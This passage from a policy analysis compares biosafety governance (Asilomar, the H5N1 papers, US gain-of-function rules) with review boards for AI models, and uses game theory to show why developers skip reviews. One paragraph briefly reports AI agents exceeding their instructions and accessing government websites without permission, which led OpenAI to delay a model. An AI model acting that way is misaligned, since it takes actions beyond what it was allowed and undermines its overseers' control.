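Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard University and Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University, who study how societies govern science, have criticised Asilomar as a model. They argue that a narrow group of scientists defined the problem before the public had a say. The participants concentrated on laboratory accidents and largely set aside biological weapons, changes to human genes, and who would own and profit from the technology. Defining the danger as an escape from a laboratory made containment experts the obvious people to manage it.

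Containment is of little use when the aim is to release an organism, as with genetically modified crops. The later conflicts over those crops were partly about corporate control and consumer choice, which the four risk levels did not address.

Berg defended the narrow agenda, arguing that the organisers had only a few days to settle an urgent safety question and that many of the other uses were still remote. The scientists also held their debates in front of journalists. Defenders add that the conference ended the pause, gave officials something practical to build on and helped win public trust.

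The defence explains well why the 1975 meeting was narrow, but the later rules kept much the same focus. The members of the Cambridge panel also learned enough in a few months to recommend workable rules, which weakens any claim that only specialists could have handled the subject. Percy Liang's complaint that three companies had written the 2022 joint statement without enough outside involvement is similar to Jasanoff and Hurlbut's.

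Biologists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". About 300 people attended, including social scientists, ethicists and security specialists. They discussed biological weapons, AI, synthetic cells and organisms designed for use outside the laboratory, so the organisers had evidently accepted part of the criticism. Participants issued separate appeals on different subjects rather than a single set of rules. They still valued the example of scientists raising the alarm about their own work. But the field had become much larger, more commercial and more international, so it was harder for one meeting to set policy for everyone.

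### Two papers on bird flu

The Asilomar rules concerned what scientists did in the laboratory, but in 2011 the US government faced the question of whether scientists should publish their results.

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people or spreads between them, but about 59% of those with confirmed infections had died. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH funded both projects. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

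The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. It had created this expert committee after the September 11, 2001, attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, to advise federal agencies on research that could help someone cause harm.

In December 2011 the NSABB recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), board members said their decision was unanimous and that no one had made such a recommendation in the life sciences before. They thought the possible harm was unusually large and outweighed the benefits of full publication.

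Some scientists had a good reason to want the details, because health officials who knew which mutations helped the virus spread could look for them in birds and act sooner. The government therefore began planning a system to give the full papers to people with a legitimate need. As with research access to an AI model, it would have been hard to choose recipients and stop them from passing the material on. The system was not ready when the board reconsidered the papers three months later.

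The health department called the recommendations "non-binding" when it passed them to the authors and journals. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reported that Fouchier's team disagreed with the advice but sent *Science* a revised paper. *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, recognised the board's motives but stressed that the full details were important for public health.

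According to Richards in *A Call to Stop H5N1 Research*, 39 flu researchers announced in January 2012 that they would suspend experiments on H5N1 transmission for two months to allow an international discussion. NIH and other government agencies promised to observe the pause too. It lasted about a year.

The NSABB met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised versions of both papers. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that its members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further review and revision. They now thought the papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the information could improve the monitoring of wild viruses. A new government policy on risky research also influenced them, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NSABB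 Policy Update* (2012).

Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the board had "kicked the can down the road", as CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reported. NIH defended the review as scientifically rigorous. In April the health secretary and the director of NIH accepted the board's new advice, and the papers appeared in May and June.

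Because of the reversal, nobody can know whether the authors and journals would have followed the original recommendation, as the Partnership on AI observed. The early signs were mixed, since Fouchier's team had revised its paper but *Nature* was still considering what to do.

The American board had studied the danger for months but could only give advice. The Dutch government could delay or refuse publication under a law written for the export of sensitive goods. It told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper abroad, because the methods could help someone make a weapon. He said he would publish without one, then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence.

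The NSABB also did not see the papers until the teams had finished the experiments, so redaction could limit only what other people learned from them. The White House responded with rules that moved scrutiny to when agencies choose and supervise projects. The Partnership on AI similarly advised considering the consequences of research while it is still an idea.

### Changes in US policy from 2012 to 2026

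Much of the later debate concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a microbe a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily or infecting another species. US policy on it has changed repeatedly:

| Date | Government action |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Orders agencies to review projects on certain dangerous microbes for possible misuse |
| 2014 | Pauses funding for some gain-of-function work and gives universities a part in reviewing risky projects |
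| 2017 | Ends the pause and requires a health department panel to review projects that might create a pandemic virus |
| 2024 | Announces a combined policy, to take effect in May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Suspends funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work and orders a replacement for the 2024 policy |
| July 2026 | Bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work |

Critics thought the earlier rules were too weak. Reason (2025) reports that the 2017 panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. It also argues that NIH kept funding gain-of-function work on coronaviruses in Wuhan during the 2014 pause, although NIH officials denied that the work met the government's definition. Even a binding rule can have little effect if a funder decides which of its own projects count as dangerous.

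The repeated changes were hard on the people who had to apply the rules. In *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (2025), Gillum, Knight and Vogel asked biosafety staff about the 2024 policy, which the government rescinded soon after introducing it.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes that can make research dangerous, including helping a microbe spread, resist treatment or evade immunity, and recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund research that aims at such an outcome, or has a substantial risk of producing it, if it could seriously harm society. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

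Suppose a university researcher wants a federal grant to study how a flu virus changes under pressure from antibodies. She does not intend to make the virus more dangerous but thinks this could happen, so she must say so in writing. A committee of at least five specialists at her university helps her assess the risks and benefits and plan how to avoid the forbidden outcomes. If the agency wants to fund her project, a single national body reviews it, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.

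Like the board that Liang and colleagues proposed, the national body only advises. But the agency it advises controls the funding, and researchers cannot get a grant for such a project without going through the review. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers reported no such risk, as a check against false denials.

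Privately funded work again falls largely outside the ban. A university with federal life-science funding must report potentially dangerous projects even when someone else funds them. The government only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar procedures, though it warns that failing to do so may hurt their chances of getting federal funding later. It acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require new legislation.

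The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Of 40 projects the government paused in 2025, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, warned that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, and its chief strategy officer called for investment in safer facilities instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

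The paused projects had to wait for the new procedures. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 90 days (until October) to create the review body and 120 days (until November) to publish guidance. Funding conditions can stop research quickly, but they can also delay useful work for more than a year while officials work out what the conditions mean.

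The ban does not normally cover purely computational research, such as using an AI model to design a virus. The rules apply once a researcher proposes to make the organism. The White House will instead set up a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Some scientists want earlier controls. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed a plan to restrict certain infectious disease data, much as hospitals restrict health records, so that developers could not freely train models on it.

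### An advisory board and risk levels for AI

In its 2021 white paper, the Partnership on AI encouraged AI researchers to explore whether they needed a body like the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. It hoped they would not wait for an AI equivalent of the anthrax letters before creating one. It had already discussed the bird flu dispute in a 2020 blog post, *What the AI Community Can Learn From Sneezing Ferrets*.

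The Partnership mentioned two weaknesses of this approach. The NSABB is an American body, so other countries would need their own, and the bird flu case left its influence uncertain. The approach would also be harder to apply to AI developers. The NSABB could review the H5N1 papers because the government had funded the research and two journals were still deciding whether to publish it. A company that funds its own AI model and announces it on its own website needs neither a public funder nor a journal.

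A board would also have to work faster, because advice to withhold a model is less useful if others build it during the review. The NSABB's two reviews and the government's final decision took about six months. About six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, more than five groups had replicated it.

The Partnership also proposed risk levels for AI research, modelled on the biosafety levels that biologists use for laboratories. Besides large-scale automation and the impersonation of people, it suggested a higher level for research that:

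- affects vulnerable groups or uses protected characteristics such as race;
- makes a significant advance in a contentious area;
- departs radically from the usual designs for AI systems;
- could be used to violate human rights or damage institutions.

The Partnership thought that funders could use the levels to choose projects, and that conferences could use them to decide which papers needed closer review. But it did not define the levels or attach precautions to them. Biologists called an experiment "moderate risk" so that everyone would know which cabinets, gloves and bacteria to use. An AI researcher who learned only that a project was "high risk" would still have to work out which precautions to take.

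Anthropic published a fuller version for its own models in 2023. Its AI Safety Levels, also loosely modelled on biosafety levels, linked a model's dangerous abilities to security and deployment measures. The company wrote the levels and judged which one applied, whereas a biologist with an NIH grant is overseen by a committee and a funder.

### How releasing a model differs from a biology experiment

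NIH could enforce its guidelines because most early recombinant DNA researchers depended on public grants. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta paid for most of the largest language models themselves, so a similar grant condition would have reached university researchers but not these companies. BigScience was a partial exception, because it trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, and the French government could have made its help conditional on a review before release. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists at publicly funded institutions should help settle the rules for a new technology early, since it would be too late once companies dominated the research. By 2020, companies already dominated work on the largest language models.

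Few laboratories could make recombinant DNA in 1974, and many of their leaders knew one another, so a letter could reach most of them. The later pause in flu research was announced with only 39 signatures. Training a model as large as GPT-3 also took skills and equipment that few organisations had in 2022, so an agreement among developers was possible. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can modify the model without the skill or money to train one. Kilcher needed only a public model, a public dataset and some time to modify one.

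API access somewhat resembles physical containment, because the model stays on the developer's computers and outsiders work with it under supervision. The developer can also switch it off, which biologists cannot do to an escaped virus. An equivalent of the weakened bacteria, which were meant to die if they escaped, is harder to find, because a model would need a built-in limit that survived copying and retraining. In 2022 developers had no reliable limit of this kind, and people could remove safety training by fine-tuning the weights.

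Comparing a released model to an escaped microbe can exaggerate the danger. Many language-model harms, such as spam, are far smaller than a pandemic. Bacteria and viruses also multiply without help, while model weights do nothing until a person or program copies and runs them. In this respect, the H5N1 papers are a closer parallel than Asilomar, because the concern with both the papers and model weights is that someone will misuse published information that the journal or developer cannot take back.

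Biologists still disagree about how to classify risk, although the scientists at Asilomar could build on an existing US classification of dangerous microbes and could study whether bacteria survived or caused disease. In its 2026 consultation, NIH asked whether assessments should still start from a microbe's traditional risk group or instead from the laboratory's safety level. The White House replaced lists of particular microbes with broad descriptions of dangerous outcomes, and critics immediately complained that researchers could not tell what the descriptions covered. Eighteen experts considered the same evidence on Fouchier's revised paper and split 12 to 6.

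AI researchers in 2022 had less basis for judging risk than biologists did. A general language model has no single use to assess, and its risk depends on who has access, what other tools they have and which abilities they discover after release. GPT-3 might belong at a low risk level as a writing aid and a higher one as a source of fake product reviews. Developers could test models for particular abilities, but they had no agreed tests for the dangers that mattered most and no common scale for comparing them. A review panel could still have sorted the easy cases, as biosafety committees routinely do, but it would have struggled most with the largest new models, whose developers most needed advice.

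## Review boards inside institutions: human-subjects boards, Stanford's ethics review and company boards

At US universities, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on people before it begins. By 2021, some commentators wanted similar boards for AI. Stanford University had by then started a separate review of the harms to society that IRBs leave out, and Microsoft and OpenAI were setting up a joint board to examine new models before release.

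### What an IRB can stop and what it may consider

The US rules on research ethics are a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors observed Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them. In the Belmont Report of 1979, a federal commission set out principles for research on people. The health department and 15 other agencies later adopted uniform regulations (AmeriCorps, 2022), which researchers call the Common Rule.

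The current version appears in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). An IRB needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no ties to the institution. Members may not help decide on a project in which they have a conflict of interest. The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and it must explain a refusal in writing and let the researcher respond. University officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has refused. The board can also halt a study that causes unexpected serious harm to its subjects.

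Much of this power comes from federal money. Federal agencies may support research on people only if the institution promises in writing to follow the rule and, unless the research is exempt, certifies that an IRB has approved the study. A company that pays for its own research is outside the rule unless another federal regulation covers the work, as with drug trials.

The US Common Rule for human-subjects research applies when researchers interact with living people or use private information that identifies them. Most AI researchers who train models on existing text do neither, and the rule exempts research on identifiable information that is already public. A federally funded team could therefore probably train a language model on public web pages without full institutional review board (IRB) approval, regardless of what the model could do.

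Even when the rule covers a study, it limits which risks an IRB should consider. An IRB "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. Yet the same paragraph counts the importance of the expected knowledge as a benefit. In a study of how well a chatbot persuades volunteers, for example, an IRB could count the scientific value of the results but should ignore the chance that propagandists would use them.

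This limit exists because almost any action carries some risk of harm, as Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* acknowledges, and a board that could speculate freely might block nearly anything. Institutions can go further than the rule requires. Microsoft's research division has run an ethics programme since 2013 that also considers communities and societies, but *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) calls such a broad view rare.

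Yannic Kilcher's 4chan bots illustrate the difference between risks to participants and risks to society. If a university researcher with a federal grant had planned them as a study of how users reacted, an IRB would probably have had to review the plan, because the bots interacted with people and deceived them. The board would have had little basis for considering whether publishing the model's weights might help other harassers. Kilcher was working as a YouTuber, so no IRB had authority over his decisions to run the bots and publish the weights.

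### The Partnership on AI's four objections

In an appendix to its 2021 white paper, the Partnership on AI gave four reasons not to rely on institutional review boards (IRBs) to deal with the downstream consequences of AI research.

Companies fund much AI research themselves, so US law would not require them to get an IRB's approval for it. The Partnership also thought that exemptions for second-hand data and quality assurance might exclude much of the remaining research from review. For example, a company that tests two versions of a chatbot on its customers could call this quality assurance.

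Another problem was the boards' focus on participants. In principle, this is the easiest to fix, since federal officials could rewrite the sentence about long-range effects. But IRBs would then need different members, because someone who can judge a consent form may know little about disinformation or computer security.

The Partnership also pointed out that countries differ in their ideas about ethics and how they organise their boards, while the effects of AI research cross borders. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts*, for example, reports that applicants to the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme filled in an ethics checklist and that, before a grant was awarded, at least two outside experts examined any proposal that needed a full screening. In Britain, the Economic and Social Research Council may suspend or end a grant if an ethics committee requires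 changes so large that the project no longer qualifies for support, according to its *Framework for research ethics*. Public money gives both systems much of their force, as it does in the United States, so private funding is a bigger obstacle than differences between countries.

The last objection was that IRBs are complex and need many resources. The Partnership thought it would take considerable effort to create the regulations and recruit the staff for an AI version. It noted that some organisations were exploring independent bodies with a similar role, but expected these to take a while to become standard. Stanford avoided some of this work by starting with a single grant programme and no new regulations.

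### How Stanford's Ethics and Society Review works

In Stanford University's *Q&A*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein traces the Ethics and Society Review to an email from the philosopher Debra Satz about a rejected grant application. She remarked that institutional review boards (IRBs) looked at risks to human subjects rather than risks to human society. Bernstein, Satz and several colleagues started the review in 2020 with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which funds research across the university. Most AI research at Stanford never went before an IRB, but AI researchers there often sought funding, so the group made the review a condition of HAI's grants.

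The first year's procedure worked as follows:

1. Researchers attach a statement of at least one page to their grant proposal. They describe the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also propose principles for reducing these risks and explain how they will apply them.
2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and passes on only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and give a score from 1 to 5 for how concerned they are, which the researchers do not see.
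4. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that caused most concern. It clears some projects and asks other teams to respond to its comments.
5. These teams reply and may promise changes. The exchange normally takes one or two weeks.
6. The panel sends HAI a recommendation. HAI makes the final decision, and releases the money only when the review is complete.

The organisers added the part about principles because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

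One team of six professors proposed AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. It also worried that a system trained to keep students engaged would concentrate on those least likely to drop out. The team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups, and consult experts on educational equity.

The panel got weaker commitments from a team that wanted to measure stress at work. In their statement, the researchers acknowledged that employers or repressive governments might use the technology for surveillance, but offered no specific safeguards. When the panel asked for some, the researchers explained how they would protect their own data but not what would happen once someone sold the technology. After further discussion, the panel accepted their promise to explain the privacy protections in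 every paper from the project. Other researchers might copy these protections, but an employer could still buy a version without them.

### What the first-year evaluation measured

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large projects and 35 for smaller seed grants. According to Bernstein and colleagues, it asked all six large teams and ten of the seed teams to respond to its comments, and eventually supported every proposal.

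Bernstein and colleagues sorted the concerns in the 35 seed proposals by theme:

| Concern | Raised by researchers | Raised by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Leaving affected people out of the design | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

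For 26 of the 35 proposals, panel members raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. Authors writing alone, as most did for NeurIPS in 2020, would probably have missed these risks. But many applicants still described risks to participants, which an IRB would already cover.

The evaluation team surveyed the lead researchers of the seed projects and got answers from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who replied, 58% thought the review had influenced their project's design. With so few answers, the true figure for similar researchers could be from 37% to 77%, according to Stanford University. All were willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those whom the panel had not asked to respond would do so only if they had to.

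Interviewers who belonged to neither the review panel nor HAI's faculty then spoke to 16 researchers from 15 projects. Four named a specific change they had made. An engineer working on buildings that monitor people's well-being said the team might reorganise the whole project around privacy. Six others expected the review to influence later decisions, and five thought it had changed nothing in their design. Several wanted more guidance, including one who found it hard to "poke holes in your own story".

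These answers are good evidence that Stanford researchers tolerated the review and that some found it useful. They are weaker evidence that it caused changes, because the team had not recorded the researchers' plans or attitudes beforehand and had no comparison group. A few researchers had applied to HAI partly because of the review, and all the projects in the survey had passed it, which may have made their researchers more favourable. The evaluation did not measure harm. That would require following reviewed projects and similar unreviewed ones for years to find out what people did with the results.

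The evaluation also did not test whether two panels would reach the same conclusion about a proposal. Bernstein and colleagues expected panels to raise similar levels of concern but wanted a proper study. The NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees mostly flagged different papers, suggests that agreement is hard to achieve.

Researchers disagreed about how much power the panel should have. In the survey, nobody objected more than mildly to letting it reject an especially problematic proposal. In interviews, 11 people supported this to some degree, but five of them wanted the panel to work with researchers first. Some engineers feared that the panel would block research on important questions because of speculative harms. Another researcher doubted that the panel should have much authority because, unlike an IRB, it would face no consequences for approving a harmful project.

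Bernstein and colleagues argued that the review did not threaten academic freedom because researchers could seek funding elsewhere. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that a researcher could use other funding to continue a project after a refusal.

### The review's record from 2020 to 2026

Stanford HAI (2024) reported to the US National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the review had covered over 160 proposals by more than 250 researchers, for over $67 million in funding. Bias was a concern in 80% of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, the worsening of existing inequalities in 60%, privacy in 45% and errors by the AI system in 34%.

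These percentages measure how often researchers or reviewers thought of a risk, so they are weak evidence of how often harm followed. They also depend on the questions asked. In the first year, the researchers or the panel raised misuse for at most 18 of the 35 seed proposals (51%), a maximum that assumes they never both raised it for the same project. The organisers then gave applicants a list of common concerns, which may explain part of the rise to 61%, and more capable AI may also explain some of it.

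One project raised a problem much like that of releasing a risky model. The researchers wanted to build software that predicts whether a new chemical is toxic, and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They promised to publicise the software's proper uses and monitor what people did with it. The panel thought these measures were not enough because the software would be so attractive to malicious users. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for help. In response, the review's organisers began developing a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

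If the panel thinks no feasible precaution would be enough, it explains its reasons to the researchers and informs the funder. Stanford HAI did not report how often this happened. All 41 proposals passed in the first year, so the review's influence seems to come mostly from the changes researchers make to pass.

The NSF had asked for advice because the CHIPS and Science Act directs it to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when it judges proposals, according to UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024). The Stanford group suggested that the NSF ask applicants to describe possible harms in the same place where they already describe how their work could benefit society. The agency could also add one or two reviewers with relevant expertise to its existing panels, which would probably take less time than creating a separate process. These changes would reach far more researchers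 than Stanford's review does, but only those who apply for NSF grants.

Stanford's review was still running in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* required applicants to submit a one-page statement and listed the panel's recommendation among the selection criteria. HAI planned to make about 25 awards of up to $75,000 each. In the previous round, 272 teams applied and 29 won a total of $2.17 million, according to Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026). A seed grant would not pay for training a model as large as GPT-3, so the review mostly affects people who study, adapt or apply models that others have built.

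### The joint Microsoft–OpenAI board

A company's review board needs something other than grants to make people cooperate. Bernstein and colleagues suggested that companies could tie ethics reviews to hiring decisions. Microsoft and OpenAI instead tied theirs to model releases.

Microsoft and OpenAI worked closely together, and Microsoft used OpenAI's models in its products. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes their joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures date from 2021. The companies agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model was first released or later deployed. Reviewers would try to discover what the model could do and consider its safety. Microsoft said the companies had used this process for several advanced models, including GPT-4.

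The companies set up the board and wrote its procedures themselves, and they have said little publicly about its members or votes. They required a review for models above certain thresholds, but this requirement alone did not give the board the power to block a release.

A reported test in India suggests that the board had trouble enforcing even the review. In 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft reportedly tested it on Indian users of its Bing search engine without their knowledge. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the source of these claims, an investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

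This report and Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 could both be true, because the board could have reviewed the model after the test and before its wider release. In that case, people would have been using the model before the board had cleared it. Microsoft already had a working copy, so it did not need the board's cooperation to run the test.

The Indian users were in some ways like the subjects of an experiment. Researchers with a US federal grant who wanted to study how people reacted to an unreleased model would normally need an IRB's approval, even for a study abroad, and the users' consent unless the IRB waived it. The Common Rule, which sets these requirements, would not normally apply to a company testing its own product with its own money.

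### OpenAI's advisers and its safety committee

In December 2023 OpenAI announced a Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own staff, to review reports on the dangers of its most advanced models. ETV Bharat reported that the group would send its reports to the company's leaders and its board of directors at the same time. This made it harder for executives to keep bad news from the directors. The leaders would decide whether to release a model, and the directors could reverse their decision.

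The directors could overrule a release only if the tests were good enough to reveal a problem. In spring 2024, some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush the tests of GPT-4o for a May launch, according to three people who spoke anonymously to reporters. Before testing began, the company had invited staff to a launch party, the Sun Journal reported. An executive who has already set a launch date is likely to resent advice to delay, and safety staff who expect this may be less willing to give it.

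In May 2024, OpenAI's directors created a Safety and Security Committee. Chief executive Sam Altman was one of its first members but left that September, when it became an oversight committee of directors chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee has more power than the advisory group because it can delay a release until the company has dealt with the committee's safety concerns. It is also more independent of management, although its members are still directors of the company whose products they judge. The committee keeps its proceedings confidential, and in an interview in late 2025 Kolter declined to say whether it had ever held back a model.

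OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised concerns, Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A week earlier, OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission.

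The delay shows that safety concerns can stop a launch at OpenAI, but it is less clear who stopped this one. Jain did not mention the committee in the remarks that Beaumont quotes, so it may have ordered the delay, endorsed a decision by managers or played no part. OpenAI was also under outside pressure, since the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Without a published decision, other developers cannot learn what standard the model failed to meet.

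### How the boards compare

| | IRB | Stanford's ethics review | Company boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before research on people begins, and sometimes during it | Before a grant is paid | Usually after training and before release |
| Scope | Risks to the people studied | Risks to society, to groups within it and to the world | Dangerous abilities and the safety of the company's models |
| Independence | Includes someone from outside the institution and excludes members with a conflict of interest | Stanford staff, mostly from outside the project's field or team | Company representatives, or directors in the case of OpenAI's committee |
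| Power to refuse | Can refuse, and officials cannot overrule it | Can advise against funding, but HAI decides | OpenAI's committee can delay a release; Microsoft reportedly bypassed the joint board |
| Record of decisions | Detailed minutes, open to federal inspectors | Published totals and some examples | Very little |

The differences in timing matter for foundation models. Suppose a Stanford team wins a grant to adapt an open language model to answer chemistry questions using published papers, and plans to share the weights. An IRB would probably have no reason to review the project, because the team isn't studying people. The ethics panel could ask about poisons and persuade the team to promise to share the weights only with approved researchers. But the panel has to decide before the model exists. If the finished model is much better at designing poisons than anyone expected, HAI has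 already paid the grant, and the panel may not find out until the team's next report.

A company board that reviewed the same model after training could look at test results instead of guesses. It could also recommend an intermediate step, such as API access with a filter for dangerous questions. By then, though, the company would have paid for the training and might have promised the model to customers. The people deciding whether to delay its release would also work for the company or sit on its board of directors.

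## Why none of the proposals became binding

None of the proposals of 2020–2022 let an outsider penalise a developer for releasing a foundation model, although they differed in whom they addressed and who made the final decision.

| Proposal | Whom it addressed | Who made the final decision | What refusal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS impact statements, 2020 | Authors of conference papers | The conference's organisers | Possible rejection of the paper |
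| Partnership on AI recommendations, 2021 | Researchers, their managers, conferences and journals | Each of them separately | Nothing |
| Stanford review board, 2022 | Developers willing to share models with researchers | The developer | Bad publicity, for a developer that had joined |
| Joint statement by Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, 2022 | Companies that provide language models | Each company | Nothing |
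| BLOOM licence, 2022 | People who used or adapted BLOOM | BigScience, or a court if BigScience sued | A possible lawsuit |
| Letter on GPT-4chan, 2022 | Yannic Kilcher | Each signatory | Damage to his reputation |

Only NeurIPS and BigScience had formal penalties, which applied to paper authors and model users, respectively. A company whose paper was rejected by NeurIPS could still sell the model. The groups that addressed developers' release decisions could use only advice and publicity to influence them.

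### Why skipping a review pays

Companies in most industries have reasons to make their products safe, because customers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that these reasons were weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and few rules applied specifically to AI. All three authors worked at OpenAI.

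Competition makes matters worse if launching first brings an advantage. One company cuts its safety work to launch sooner, and its rivals cut theirs to keep up. They all end up in much the same position relative to one another, but with riskier products. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating.

Askell and colleagues use letters for the payoffs, which are replaced here with invented numbers to make the problem easier to follow. Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to put a new model through an outside review before releasing it. The first number in each cell is A's gain, and the second is B's.

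| | B reviews | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A skips** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B reviews, A gets 3 by reviewing and 4 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 1 by reviewing and 2 by skipping. A gets 1 more by skipping in both cases, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore skip and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both reviewed.

Trusting each other would not help them. If A thinks B will review with probability *p*, A can expect:

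- from reviewing: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
- from skipping: 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*

Skipping review has a payoff 1 higher than reviewing, whatever the value of *p*. A penalty *F* reduces the payoff from skipping to 2 + 2*p* − *F*, so reviewing becomes the better choice only when *F* is greater than 1. If outsiders discover only one skipped review in four, the penalty for each one discovered must exceed 4.

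The Partnership on AI and the three companies set *F* at zero. Under the Stanford proposal, *F* was only the embarrassment of overruling the board.

Changes other than a penalty can also alter the result. Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust, a larger gain when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that defects alone, and a worse outcome when everyone defects. Trust starts to matter once the other payoffs change. Suppose customers dislike unreviewed models, so that a developer who skips review alone gets 2.5 instead of 4. Reviewing is then the better choice for A if A thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to review. In that situation, a review board that made developers' conduct visible could have helped even without a penalty.

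Other industries offer some support for this account. Askell and colleagues compare two American self-regulation programmes, one for nuclear power plants and one for chemical manufacturers. Observers generally consider the nuclear programme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the programme and punish violations. Drug companies also want to launch quickly, but liability and regulation stop them from competing by cutting safety below a certain level.

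The two-developer example exaggerates the problem in some ways. Developers release models repeatedly, so one that reviews its model this year can respond next year to a rival that skipped review. Being first may also be worth less than it seems, since a later company can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. But developers can respond to what a rival does only if they can see it, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement to develop AI responsibly.

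### One dissenter is enough

A dangerous release could happen even if no developer wanted an advantage over the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. Each member wants only the common good but may misjudge whether the step would serve it. If the step is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates its value and goes ahead. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

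If each of *N* developers has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to release a dangerous model, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one releases it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each developer independently has a 10% chance (*p*) of misjudging, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten.

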